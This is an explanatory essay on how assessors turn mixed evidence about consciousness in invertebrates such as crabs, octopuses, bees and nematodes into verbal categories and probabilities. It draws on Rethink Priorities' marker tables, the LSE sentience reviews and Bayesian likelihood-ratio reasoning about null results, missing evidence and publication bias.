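# From qualitative evidence of consciousness to probabilities: verbal bands, numerical ranges and their aggregation

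## What an assessor is grading

There is no direct test for consciousness in animals or machines, so researchers who ask whether an octopus, an ant or a language model is conscious rely on indirect evidence, such as the layout of a nervous system, the kinds of learning an animal can do, or the effect of a drug on its behaviour. The findings are usually a mix of positive and negative, and some questions haven't been studied at all. Some assessors summarise the evidence in words such as "probably yes" or "strong evidence". Others give a probability, or try to convert the words into one.

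In this literature, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience often means the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, but usage varies. Rethink Priorities, a non-academic research organisation, uses "sentience" for consciousness in general and "valenced experience" for the narrower capacity. The choice of definition affects the probabilities, because an animal might be conscious without feeling anything as good or bad. Any animal with valenced experience is conscious, so a person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that an animal has valenced experience should never exceed their credence that it is conscious.

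Between May 2018 and June 2019, Rethink Priorities ran a project on invertebrate consciousness. The team chose 53 markers, meaning traits that might bear on consciousness, from nociceptors (nerve cells that detect damaging stimuli) to tool use and play, and searched the scientific literature for each one in 18 groups of organisms. Twelve groups were invertebrates. For comparison, the team also included humans, cows and chickens, which most people consider conscious, and plants, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as paramecia) and prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), which most people consider not conscious. For each marker in each group, the team either entered "unknown" or judged how likely the group was to have the marker. It didn't weight the markers, because doing so would have taken too long and any weights it could defend would have had wide ranges. It left readers to draw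 their own conclusions about which groups are conscious.

In a joint essay some months later, the four team members responded to the same evidence in different ways. Marcus Davis gave a low and a high probability for each group. Peter Hurford (later Wildeford) gave single probabilities, along with a reconstruction of what they would have been before the project. Daniela Waldhorn sorted the groups into six ordered verbal categories. Jason Schukraft declined to give estimates because he thought them premature.

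The answers about fruit flies are hard to reconcile. In the tables that Waldhorn and colleagues printed, Waldhorn's entry for flies is "probably yes", Davis's is 5% to 50%, and Hurford's is 30%, up from 10%. In ordinary English "probably" means more likely than not, yet Davis's range stops at 50% and Hurford's figure is well below that. The essay doesn't settle whether the three disagreed about flies or whether "probably yes" simply didn't mean a probability above 50%. The second is possible because Waldhorn defined the categories by kinds of evidence and thought the field too immature for any number to be informative.

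### Four things "probably" can mean

An assessor who writes "probably" beside a species' name may be reporting a credence that the species has some marker of consciousness, a credence that it is conscious, the strength of the evidence, or confidence in the assessment. These can differ for a single species, as they do for the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

The worm almost certainly has nociceptors. Rethink Priorities reported, in its findings by taxon (a named biological group), that biologists had mapped them precisely. On whether the worm is conscious, Waldhorn answered "probably no", Hurford gave less than 2% and Davis less than 1%. One reader of the essay objected that nociceptors are surely a good indicator of pain, and that anyone who put the chance as low as 1% was wildly overconfident.

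Waldhorn's reply concerned the strength of the evidence. If a nociceptor does not feed into some structure where the animal integrates information, it may trigger only a reflex, as happens in the mammalian spinal cord. The worm does not seem to have a specific region that handles spatial information and organises movement, and its escape from heat is highly stereotyped. So an assessor can be nearly sure that an animal has the marker, regard it as weak evidence, and keep a low credence in consciousness without contradiction. Conversely, Waldhorn put honey bees under "probably yes" because of their learning, social behaviour and communication, even though nobody had established whether they have nociceptors.

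Confidence in the assessment is about how far the credence would move with more evidence. Waldhorn gave moon jellyfish the same label as the worm, "probably no", but the team found no evidence either way on 64% of the markers for the jellyfish, compared with about 45% for the worm, a standard laboratory animal. Davis warned that for many invertebrates a number is largely a forecast of what future studies may reveal. A commenter on the essay suggested reporting this separately by stating the probability you expect to hold after another 1,000 hours of research. Three people might all say 45% today. One expects to end up near 42% or 47%, another thinks 30% and 70% equally likely, and the last has no idea what their figure will be. All three should accept the same bet now, but a new study would be much more useful to some of them than to others.

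The London School of Economics (LSE) reviews of invertebrates grade the strength of the evidence for sentience but do not assign probabilities. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* sets out eight neural and behavioural criteria for sentience, with a focus on pain, and gives each a confidence level that reflects the reliability and quality of the evidence. True crabs satisfy five criteria with high or very high confidence, which amounts to "strong evidence" of sentience. Crayfish and closely related lobsters satisfy three, which amounts to "substantial evidence". An earlier LSE report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), used "very strong evidence" for octopuses, which satisfied seven criteria with high or very high confidence.

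The difference matters most at the bottom of the scale. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* reports high confidence for nautiluses on only one of its eight criteria. It rates their sentience "unknown" because there has been so little research on them. Anyone who treated the count of criteria as a credence would instead infer that nautiluses are probably not sentient.

### Credence and degree of consciousness

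A credence of 0.3 that crayfish are conscious means that the assessor is 30% confident they are conscious, not that they are 30% conscious. One commenter on the 2019 essay asked what a percentage could mean when the truth about each organism is presumably 1 or 0. Schukraft, who had offered no percentages, explained them as credences in the proposition "x is sentient", where 1 is certainty that it is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Schukraft found it hard to see how consciousness could come in degrees if an organism is conscious exactly when there is something it is like to be it. Experiences can vary in intensity and senses can vary in resolution, but those are separate matters.

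Assessors can also confuse credence with degree when they grade markers, which do come in degrees. Rethink Priorities gave the example of an assessor with a credence of 0.8 that an animal's nervous system is only 40% centralised, by some standard. The assessor might instead have a credence of 0.4 that it is 80% centralised. The database could record only the credence. A long list of positive findings also doesn't show that a taxon is "more conscious" than others. Fruit flies and octopuses had many positive entries, and Rethink Priorities took this as a sign that researchers know more about them.

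Schukraft did allow for cases that no evidence could resolve. On some physicalist theories, "conscious" refers to a cluster of brain features that need not occur together. If an animal had some of them and lacked others, even a person who knew every empirical and philosophical fact could not say whether it was conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* entry describes two views of this sort. Some philosophers expect borderline cases of consciousness, as there are of baldness, though they usually grant that this is counterintuitive because a state seems to be either felt or not. Deflationary materialists go further. They hold that people form the concept of consciousness by attending to their own experiences and thinking "that sort of state". If this fails to single out one natural kind, then for large classes of animals there may be no fact about whether their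 states are of that sort.

If either view is right, it becomes less clear what the probability refers to. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness as simply present or absent in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which describes a statistical model that weighs evidence about AI systems and animals. They add that someone who rejects this may be able to read the output as a degree of determinacy, or as the expected value of a quality that comes in degrees. A figure of 0.3 could mean a 30% chance of full consciousness, or certainty about a state three tenths of the way up a scale. Both have the same expected value, but further experiments could move the 30% chance towards 0 or 1 and would not change the certainty. A graded reading also requires a scale, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, researchers are very unlikely ever to agree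 on a single scale from less to more conscious. The entry favours profiles of animals along several dimensions, with no overall score.

### From prior to posterior

The relation between strength of evidence and credence has an exact form in probability theory. A prior is a credence before some body of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how probable the finding is if the system is conscious, divided by how probable it is if the system is not. Bayes' rule then says:

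posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Shiller and colleagues start every system at a prior of 1/6, so the prior odds are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 1 to 5. If 80% of conscious systems and 20% of other systems would show a certain finding, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The posterior odds are then 4 × 1/5, or 4 to 5. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 4/5 divided by 9/5, or 4/9 (about 44%).

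Counting systems gives the same answer. If 10 of 60 systems are conscious, matching the prior of 1/6, the finding appears in 8 of those 10 and in 10 of the other 50. So 8 of the 18 systems with the finding are conscious, or 4/9.

A finding can favour consciousness by four to one and still leave it less likely than not. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, while the posterior is the credence and also depends on the prior. The same finding raises a prior of 1/2 to 80%, but a prior of 1/100 to only about 4%. Two assessors who agree completely about the evidence can therefore differ that much in their credences, and a phrase such as "strong evidence" would not reveal the difference. Shiller and colleagues chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they do not claim that it is correct. They trust the direction and size of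 each shift, and the ranking of the systems, more than the posteriors.

A marker has a high likelihood ratio only if it is much rarer in systems that lack consciousness than in systems that have it. In the 2019 project, Davis was most surprised by how common conditioned learning was. The team found reports of it in single-celled organisms, and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. Davis decided that much of this learning was unimpressive and largely disregarded it in the case for sentience, though one could instead suspect that consciousness is everywhere. Davis's decision treats the learning as almost as probable without consciousness as with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Waldhorn's argument about the worm's nociceptors works the same way. Both arguments depend on a prior conviction, though. Someone who seriously doubted that single-celled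 organisms lack experience could not use those organisms to show that learning is poor evidence.

### Rankings and distances

Verbal categories such as Waldhorn's form an ordinal scale, which shows only order, like finishing places in a race. Waldhorn stressed that neighbouring categories need not be equally far apart. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences.

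Hurford's figures give an idea of how uneven the steps between Waldhorn's categories can be. Hurford puts fruit flies at 30%, sea hares at 5% and *C. elegans* at less than 2%. Waldhorn places fruit flies two categories above sea hares, and sea hares one category above *C. elegans*. The upper two steps therefore cover 25 percentage points between them, and the lower step covers at most 5. In odds, the steps could be almost equal, because the upper two divide the odds by about 8, or a little under 3 per step, and the lower one divides them by at least 2.6. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either measure, so anyone who numbers the categories from 1 to 6 and averages the numbers is assuming that the steps are equal, which Waldhorn expressly declined to do.

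Rankings are enough for some purposes, such as choosing which animals to study next, and Davis thought they were probably more valuable than the point estimates. But a ranking is not enough for the use Schukraft had in mind, which was to multiply each probability of sentience by the number of animals to get the expected number of sentient ones. If the probability is 0.3 for bees and 0.02 for jellyfish, the expected number is 30 among 100 bees and 20 among 1,000 jellyfish. If the probability for jellyfish is 0.1 instead, their expected number rises to 100, more than the bees', even though bees still rank higher.

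Turning laboratory findings into a usable probability takes several steps. An assessor first grades the evidence for each marker, whether positive, negative or missing, and then places the species in a verbal category. Readers have to understand the category's wording as the assessor meant it. The category then needs a numerical range or, if its wording describes the strength of evidence, a likelihood ratio. The next step is to combine several assessors' judgements, and several theories of consciousness, into one figure. Someone then has to check whether the figures are trustworthy and decide how to use them and whether to publish them.

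## Grading positive, negative and missing evidence for one marker

In a motivational trade-off, an animal weighs something harmful against something it wants. Many assessors treat these trade-offs as a marker of sentience, because an animal that responded to harm only by reflex would react the same way whatever else was at stake. Experiments can in principle show whether a species makes such trade-offs, but the evidence so far is patchy, and the two main grading schemes record it differently.

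Rethink Priorities graded its 53 markers by credence. It chose one of four bands where it found direct evidence about a marker in a taxon, and one of two other labels where it found none.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Likely yes | 75% to 100% credence that the taxon has the marker |
| Lean yes | 50% to 75% |
| Lean no | 25% to 50% |
| Likely no | 0% to 25% |
| Not observed | Only indirect studies exist, and the marker did not turn up where researchers expected it |
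| Unknown | No evidence, direct or indirect |

In a later table of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, Rethink Priorities used no "not observed" label and gave "unknown" a credence of exactly 50%.

The LSE reviewers grade the state of the evidence instead. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues define five levels in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*. The definitions allow an assessor to be confident either that an animal meets a criterion or that it does not.

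| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very high confidence | No reasonable doubt remains |
| High confidence | The evidence is good, and any contrary evidence is clearly weaker |
| Medium confidence | The evidence is not reliable, good or plentiful enough for high confidence, or the contrary evidence is not clearly weaker |
| Low confidence | Some evidence exists, but too little of it is good, or it is too evenly balanced, for medium confidence |
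| No research found | Nothing relevant exists |

Jonathan Birch and colleagues used six levels in the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, with "very low" and "no confidence" at the bottom. They warned that low confidence means the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably fails the criterion. Anyone converting the review's grades into probabilities therefore can't put "low" at the bottom of the probability scale. A grade of "likely no" does mean that the marker is probably absent. The review's grades also don't always separate weak evidence from none. Schnell and colleagues have "low confidence" that nautiluses satisfy the criterion on painkillers and anaesthetics, citing a lack of direct research.

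### Trade-offs in crabs and octopuses

Hermit crabs live in shells that other animals have made, and they prefer some kinds to others. Birch and colleagues describe experiments at Queen's University Belfast in which Elwood and co-workers gave the crabs electric shocks inside their shells. On average, crabs left preferred shells at 17.7 volts and less preferred ones at 15.0 volts. In another experiment, at a constant 8 volts, 8 of 22 crabs left less preferred shells, but only 4 of 33 left preferred ones.

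Both results look like trade-offs, but the statistical evidence for both is weak. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if shell quality had no effect) was 0.0465 for the voltages and 0.047 for the departures, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The voltage figure came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the more common two-tailed test would have given 0.093. The shells also differ in shape, so the wires may simply have pressed closer to the crab in the poor ones.

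Magee and Elwood then tested the smell of a predator instead of shell quality. The smell did not change the average voltage at which crabs left their shells, but many more crabs stayed in them, even at 25 volts. The smell of a mussel, which is food, had the same effect, which is hard to explain if the crabs were weighing shock against danger. Birch and colleagues settled on medium confidence for hermit crabs and their relatives, and low confidence for true crabs.

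Under the other scheme, an assessor has to judge how probable it is that hermit crabs make trade-offs. "Lean yes" seems a fair reading of these studies. But the 2019 table has a column for true crabs, and hermit crabs belong to a different infraorder, so strictly the evidence doesn't apply to that column. The assessor would have to enter "unknown" or extrapolate from hermit crabs.

Octopuses also get medium confidence. Schnell and colleagues found no study that tested any cephalopod for trade-offs with proper controls. Octopuses do attack hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones and give up after repeated stings. They also learn to avoid a coloured ball that once brought food and now brings a mild shock. Nobody has varied the reward to see whether octopuses will tolerate more stings or shocks for a better one. A biologist could be 85% sure that octopuses make trade-offs, because they learn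 flexibly, and still agree that nobody has demonstrated it. That biologist would enter "likely yes" in one scheme and "medium confidence" in the other.

An LSE grade can fall without new data. In 2021 Birch and colleagues had high confidence that octopuses value pain relief when injured. The main evidence was an experiment by Robyn Crook, in which octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber where they received a local anaesthetic. Schnell and colleagues later pointed out that no group had received the acid followed by a dummy injection, so the preference might not depend on the anaesthetic. They gave the same experiment medium confidence.

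A different problem with credence bands is that assessors may apply a stricter standard to some species than to others. In its later table, Rethink Priorities first gave honey bees "lean yes" and pigs "lean no" for transitive inference, the ability to work out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. When the team checked, it found that researchers had held the two animals to different standards, and it moved pigs to "lean yes". People who had not done the original searches then rechecked 15% of the traits for each taxon. They moved a handful of "unknowns" to "lean yes" but didn't switch any grade between positive and negative.

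A marker can remain graded "unknown" despite a positive result. A reader asked Rethink Priorities why it listed self-recognition in ants as "unknown" when a published experiment reported that ants pass the mirror test, in which an animal cleans off a mark it can see only in its reflection. The team knew of the study but doubted the journal and had found no supporting evidence, so it kept the entry and added a note. Critics pointed out that the ants might have detected the paint chemically. If ants would have cleaned themselves with or without self-recognition, the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so "unknown" is about right.

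### When a null result counts against consciousness

Suppose 80% of conscious systems have a marker and 40% of other systems do. Finding the marker has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2. Finding that it is absent has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. If nobody has tested for the marker, and the decision not to test was unrelated to what a test would have found, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

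Absence moves the odds further than presence in this example because most conscious systems have the marker. Presence moves them further when the marker is rare among conscious systems. If 10% of conscious systems and 1% of others use tools, tool use multiplies the odds by 10, while a lack of tool use multiplies them by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. If a marker's presence is evidence for consciousness, its absence must be evidence against consciousness, even if only weak. Failing to find such a marker in a good test therefore lowers the odds, but not having tested for it does not.

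A null result is weaker evidence than an established absence, because a test can miss a marker that is there. Suppose a test detects the marker half the time when it is present and never reports it falsely. Among conscious systems, 20% lack the marker and another 40% have it but go undetected, so 60% give a null result. Among non-conscious systems, 60% lack it and 20% have it but go undetected, so 80% give a null result. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With a test that detects the marker 90% of the time, the ratio is about 0.44. With one that detects it 20% of the time, the ratio is about 0.91, so a null result is almost no evidence against consciousness.

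Birch and colleagues reason in this way, without the numbers, about a null result in shore crabs. Magee and Elwood placed crabs alternately on the two sides of a partition, each with a shelter, and gave shocks in one of the shelters. When they removed the partition, 36 of 66 crabs went first to the safe shelter and 30 to the other, which is no better than chance. But the task was hard. The crabs met the shelters one at a time, and honey bees find it harder to learn from stimuli presented one after another than from stimuli presented together. The crabs also had to apply what they had learned in a chamber that now looked different. Birch and colleagues kept their high confidence that true crabs can learn by association, which rested on better results from a laboratory in Buenos Aires.

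Doubts about null results can also weaken the case for sentience. Cuttlefish soon stop attacking a prawn inside a glass tube. They may have learned that attacking doesn't work, or merely got used to the sight (habituation). A habituated animal usually responds again after a novel stimulus. The cuttlefish did not, which favours learning. However, the groups contained between 7 and 13 animals, and Schnell and colleagues called the result poor evidence that the effect was absent. They noted that a second study, with two groups of seven, also found no renewed response, and that the two studies together were stronger evidence than either alone.

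It also matters whether the animal could have shown the behaviour. Hawaiian bobtail squid did not tend an injured fin, but the fin is hard for them to reach with their arms. Longfin squid with injured arms never groomed or guarded the wound either, although they handled other things close to it. This is about the closest the cephalopod literature comes to a tested absence. Schnell and colleagues suggest that injury makes squid more sensitive all over the body and puts them into a general state of vigilance, leaving them no particular spot to tend. They record "low confidence" that squid satisfy the criterion. An assessor using credence bands would more naturally write "lean no" or "likely no". Their explanation may be right, but if animals that feel pain usually tend their wounds, a squid that doesn't is still at least a little less likely to feel pain.

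### Three ways to fill a gap

Most gaps in the evidence are not null results. Across 12 invertebrate taxa, Rethink Priorities found no evidence on 43.6% of the combinations of marker and taxon. For motivational trade-offs the figure was 76.7%, the highest of any group of markers. How an assessor treats these gaps can affect the assessment more than the experimental results do.

Counting gaps as absences is the harshest policy, and any score that divides the number of positive findings by the total number of markers does it implicitly. With the figures above, and if the markers are independent both among conscious systems and among non-conscious ones, treating five untested markers as absent multiplies the odds by (1/3)⁵, or 1/243. A prior of 1/6 then falls to less than 0.1%, even though nobody has tested any of the five. True crabs satisfy five of the eight LSE criteria, and there is little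 good evidence either way on the other three. If every criterion had a ratio of 2 when met and 1/3 when absent, counting the three as absent would raise a prior of 1/6 to only 19%, while leaving them out would raise it to 86%.

Leaving out untested criteria is right if the lack of tests is uninformative. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (2021) does this with a list of 17 criteria for pain. Decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) meet 14. Nobody has reported experiments on the other three, which are taking painkillers voluntarily, accepting a disadvantage to get them, and learning from relief, so decapods meet every criterion tested. This result is weaker evidence of pain if researchers began with the easier tests, and also because it pools findings from many species.

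The remaining policy is to estimate the missing entry from related animals. For its later table, Rethink Priorities looked first for studies of the species, then of its family, then of its order, and used the wider results where it seemed plausible that they applied to the species. Birch and colleagues argue against requiring a separate assessment of each of the roughly 15,000 decapod species, since the law already protects all vertebrates based on evidence from a few well-studied ones, such as laboratory rats. Schnell and colleagues have high confidence that squid can learn by association, even though the squid experiments are few and flawed, because they think squid are unlikely to lack an ability that octopuses and cuttlefish have.

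Evidence from related species can mislead, however. In one species of crab, morphine reduced defensive responses to shock and to a passing shadow, and an opioid-blocking drug cancelled the effect. The same laboratory could not reproduce its opioid findings in another species of crab. Jason Schukraft, writing for Rethink Priorities, gave an extreme hypothetical case. If 50 arthropods each had only one marker, all different, a table with a single column for "arthropod" would make it look as though arthropods had all 50.

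An estimated entry should also have less effect than an observed one. With a prior of 1/6 and the marker from the main example, the credence would be 2/7 (about 29%) if the marker were present and 1/16 (about 6%) if it were absent. If an assessor judges from related species that there is an 80% chance the marker is present, they should average the two credences with weights of 80% and 20%, which gives about 24%.

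The same calculation shows a problem with reading "unknown" as 50%. A neutral entry has to equal the chance that an animal has the marker before anyone looks, and that chance differs from marker to marker. For this marker, 50% does no harm, because the credence only goes from 16.7% to 17.4%. But the tool-use marker is rare even among conscious systems, and its neutral entry is 2.5%. Entering 50% for it would raise the credence from 17% to 41% just because nobody had done a study.

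### Publication and taxonomic bias

All of this assumes that evidence is missing for reasons unrelated to whether the marker is present. Rethink Priorities gives two reasons to doubt this. Positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, and academics who know this have an incentive to study traits they already expect to find.

Suppose researchers test half of all markers, and journals publish every positive result but only 30% of the negative ones. For a conscious system, a marker has no published result if nobody tested it (50%) or if a test came out negative and went unpublished (50% × 20% × 70%, or 7%), for a total of 57%. For a system that isn't conscious, the total is 50% plus 50% × 60% × 70%, or 71%. A missing result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.57/0.71, or about 0.8. Five missing results multiply the odds of consciousness by about 1/3, the same as one negative test.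 Five negative tests would multiply them by 1/243.

The ratio for silence depends heavily on how many of the markers researchers have tested. If they had tested 90%, it would be about 0.47. If they had tested 5%, it would be 0.99. Silence about a standard laboratory animal such as the fruit fly should therefore count for more than silence about a nautilus. Silence can also be evidence when every result is published, because researchers may have a fair idea which experiments will work. If this leads them to test 70% of the markers that an animal has and only 30% of those that it lacks, silence has a ratio of 0.38/0.54, or about 0.7. None of these rates is known for research on invertebrates, so the figures show only the likely size of the correction.

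Taxonomic bias is researchers' preference for some kinds of animal over others. Rethink Priorities cites evidence that large, endangered, charismatic or human-looking animals attract more study, and that work on popular species is more likely to be published. If nobody has tested an animal because it is small and unglamorous, the missing evidence gives the assessor no new information, since they already knew those facts about the animal. But the bias does distort comparisons between species based on their number of positive findings.

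Publication bias can also inflate positive findings. In the Rethink Priorities team's joint essay, Peter Hurford's main reason for caution about invertebrates was a substantial chance that the papers were biased towards surprising, publishable conclusions. If a fifth of the animals that lack a marker still yield a published positive result, the ratio for a positive finding drops from 2 to about 1.6. This discount should apply to evidence like the hermit crab experiments, which had two p-values just under 0.05.

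### Schemes that rarely record a failure

*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* reports high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish each satisfy six criteria and that squid satisfy five. The reviewers were never confident that a group failed a criterion. Whenever a group, including the nautiluses, was not found to satisfy one, the reason was insufficient evidence. The 2021 review had the same result for both cephalopods and decapods. Negative grades are also scarce in Rethink Priorities' tables. Rethink Priorities reports that fewer than 4% of the entries on learning and on reactions to harmful stimuli in the 2019 table were negative.

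Birch and colleagues reasonably explain that the government asked about cephalopods and decapods because they were plausible candidates for sentience, and that a review of jellyfish might well have ended in very high confidence that they fail the criteria. That result would answer the worry if somebody carried out such a review. At present, the only sign that an animal can fail the criteria is the reviewers' remark that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly satisfy any of them on current evidence, which is not the same as failing them.

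The squid example suggests a further reason. When an animal didn't show the behaviour the criterion requires, the reviewers looked for another explanation, found one and recorded weak evidence. They scrutinised positive results just as closely, and a weak positive is also rated "medium" or "low". But a strong positive can be rated "high", whereas it is hard to say what observations would give anyone high confidence that a squid fails to protect its wounds.

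If failures are never counted, the number of satisfied criteria can only go up as research continues. In the earlier example, 40% of systems that aren't conscious have the marker, which multiplies their odds of being conscious by 2. The other 60% lack it, which should multiply their odds by 1/3. The average multiplier is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so testing such systems does not raise their odds on average. If an assessor treats each absence as missing evidence, with a ratio of 1, the average becomes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Over eight independent markers, that compounds to nearly 15, so enough research would make almost any system look like a candidate for consciousness.

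This matters less for the LSE framework's original purpose, which is to decide when an animal deserves precautionary protection. On that view, missing a sentient animal is worse than protecting one that feels nothing. Even so, Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, look for revisions that would reduce false positives while keeping the precautionary aim. The issue matters more when turning the grades into probabilities, because evidence must be able to lower a probability.

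### Negative controls

The 40% figure for systems without consciousness has so far been an assumption. Assessors can estimate it using negative controls, which are systems they are confident are not conscious. If these systems also show the marker, it is weaker evidence than it seemed. Plants and microbes served as negative controls in Rethink Priorities' 2019 table, and Davis discounted conditioned learning because single-celled organisms and the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine were capable of it.

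Suppose that such findings raise the estimate for systems without consciousness from 40% to 70%. The ratio for presence falls from 2 to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and the ratio for absence moves from 1/3 to 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, so both results become weaker evidence. When a marker is found in almost all systems, however, its absence can still be strong evidence. If 99% of conscious systems and 90% of others can be conditioned, successful conditioning has a ratio of 1.1, but proven failure has a ratio of 0.01/0.1, or 1/10. Davis therefore had good reason to be unimpressed by animals that can be conditioned, though proof that an animal cannot be conditioned would still count against its being conscious.

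The LSE reviewers use similar controls, though not under that name. Severed octopus arms pull away from a pinch or from acid but not from a gentle touch, so withdrawal alone is weak evidence about the whole octopus. The nematode *C. elegans* tolerates more danger when it is hungry, but a simple mechanism in which hunger dampens the detection of threats can produce this apparent trade-off. Birch and colleagues therefore did not count a superficially similar result in crayfish, which avoid light more when stressed, as good evidence of trade-offs. The learning criterion has also become stricter. In 2021 any associative learning about harmful stimuli could satisfy it, but Schnell and colleagues require more than the simplest kind of classical conditioning, in which one signal overlaps in time with the stimulus.

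Reports about controls also need grading. In 1981 Dunn and Barnes claimed that shore crabs could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks even after the brain had been disconnected from the rest of the nervous system. If that were true, avoidance learning would not need a brain, which would undermine the criterion. Birch and colleagues rejected the result for two reasons. Dunn and Barnes had excluded 40% of their data, and the effect was not significant when those data were included. They had also calculated 20 separate p-values to get four below 0.05.

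Choosing controls is harder. Bacteria and plants differ from crabs in so many ways that their failure to make trade-offs is little evidence about whether a crab could make them without feeling anything. The most useful control would be an animal with a complex brain and no consciousness, but nobody can identify one with confidence. Rethink Priorities looked for a closer comparison by asking, for each marker, whether it can operate unconsciously in humans. People can pull away from a harmful stimulus without awareness, for instance, and simple forms of learning often work unconsciously too. This comparison is closer in one respect, because the unconscious process occurs in a complex brain. But the person is still conscious, and a process that runs without awareness in a human might not exist in an animal that had never been conscious.

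## Placing a species in a verbal category

After grading every marker, an assessor still has to reach a verdict on the species. Daniela Waldhorn described the kind of evidence that belongs to each of six verbal categories and put each taxon in the category it fitted best. The LSE reviewers counted how many of eight criteria an animal satisfied and used the total to determine the wording of the verdict. The two methods rank honey bees and cockroaches in opposite orders.

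### Waldhorn's six categories

In the essay written with colleagues, Waldhorn presents the categories as a non-expert's preliminary attempt. Five are for invertebrates, and Waldhorn added "very probably no" for the plants and microbes used as comparisons.

| Category | Evidence that belongs to it | Taxa |
|---|---|---|
| Very probably yes | Direct evidence of features that experts consider necessary for consciousness; plentiful signs of flexible behaviour, emotion and cognitive skill; human-like responses to several drugs; some agreement among prominent scientists and philosophers | Octopuses |
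| Probably yes | The same kinds of evidence, but less complete, less plentiful, more recent or more open to dispute; less agreement among experts | Honey bees, decapods, fruit flies |
| Possibly yes | Several relevant features, mostly in behaviour; the nerve structures behind any good or bad feelings remain unclear | Ants, spiders, cockroaches |
| Possibly no | Reactions to harm and some associative learning, but very little evidence of trade-offs, moods or cognitive sophistication; still more positive than negative evidence | Sea hares |
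| Probably no | Very little evidence of the necessary features; reactions to harm may be reflexes; indirect research suggests that some features are absent | Earthworms, *C. elegans*, moon jellyfish |
| Very probably no | No solid evidence of the necessary features; general agreement among scientists that the organisms are not conscious | Plants, protists, prokaryotes |

Waldhorn took the supposedly necessary features from earlier work on animal pain and welfare. The neural features include nociceptors or something equivalent, centralised information processing, and a structure that functions like the vertebrate midbrain. The behavioural ones include self-defence, learning from pain relief, and moving away from a harmful stimulus in a way that reflects its strength and direction. The signs of flexible behaviour include motivational trade-offs, memory, navigation, tool use, and learning more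 demanding than simple association.

Waldhorn placed ants in the "possibly yes" category. The top two categories require direct evidence of the necessary features, and Waldhorn found little evidence that ants have a pain system. "Possibly yes" requires only several relevant features, mainly in behaviour, even if the nerve structures remain unclear. Social ants qualify because they learn well and have complex social lives. Waldhorn did not treat their tiny brains as evidence against consciousness, because their nerve cells are also very small. Spiders (especially jumping spiders) and cockroaches show similar abilities to a lesser extent, and the evidence for cockroaches is the weakest of the three.

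Sea hares are marine molluscs related to snails. Biologists have studied their nervous systems in detail, but Waldhorn saw too little evidence to conclude that they have a pain system, which rules out the top two categories. The choice among the remaining categories depends on behavioural evidence. There is considerable evidence that sea hares learn and behave flexibly, but some studies found very rigid responses, and evidence of trade-offs or moods is scarce, so they do not qualify for "possibly yes". Waldhorn still placed them above "probably no", judging that the positive evidence exceeded the negative.

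Honey bees are harder to place. Under the criteria as written, the lack of evidence for a pain system should count against putting them in "probably yes", as it did for ants. Waldhorn evidently judged that the bees' behaviour outweighed this lack, but ants also have complex social behaviour. The criteria include no rule for how far one kind of evidence can make up for a lack of another, so a second assessor could follow them faithfully and put bees and ants in the same category.

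Calling nociceptors "necessary" adds to the difficulty, because if consciousness required them, nobody should be more confident that bees are conscious than that bees have nociceptors. The manuscript of *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* makes the narrower claim that nociceptors are necessary for pain. People born unable to feel pain are plainly conscious, and a bee without nociceptors might likewise see or smell consciously without ever feeling pain. Waldhorn's placement of bees makes sense if nociceptors are necessary only for pain, but then they don't belong on a list of features necessary for consciousness in general.

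### What the categories take for granted

Waldhorn put sea hares in "possibly no" while judging the evidence more positive than negative. Evidence that favours consciousness overall raises the credence, so the credence can end up below one half only if it started there. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of R, the credence stays below one half only if the prior was below 1/(1 + R), which is 25% for a ratio of 3 and 10% for a ratio of 9.

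Waldhorn doesn't state a prior. A low one is defensible for a sea slug, but an assessor who began at 50% could accept the category's description and still have to reject its label, "possibly no". "More positive than negative evidence" might instead refer to the number of findings. Two weak positive findings with likelihood ratios of 1.2 and one negative finding with a ratio of 1/3 combine to 0.48, which counts against consciousness although the positives outnumber the negatives. Even a prior of 50% would then fall to 32%, and the label would make sense. But the category would depend on the number of findings, regardless of their strength.

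Agreement among scientists raises a different problem, because the scientists formed their opinions from much the same findings that the assessor uses. Suppose the findings about an animal have a combined likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a prior of 1/6 to 44%. If the assessor treats expert agreement as a separate finding with a ratio of 3, the credence rises to 71%. This second increase is double counting when the experts know nothing beyond those findings and reason from them as the assessor does.

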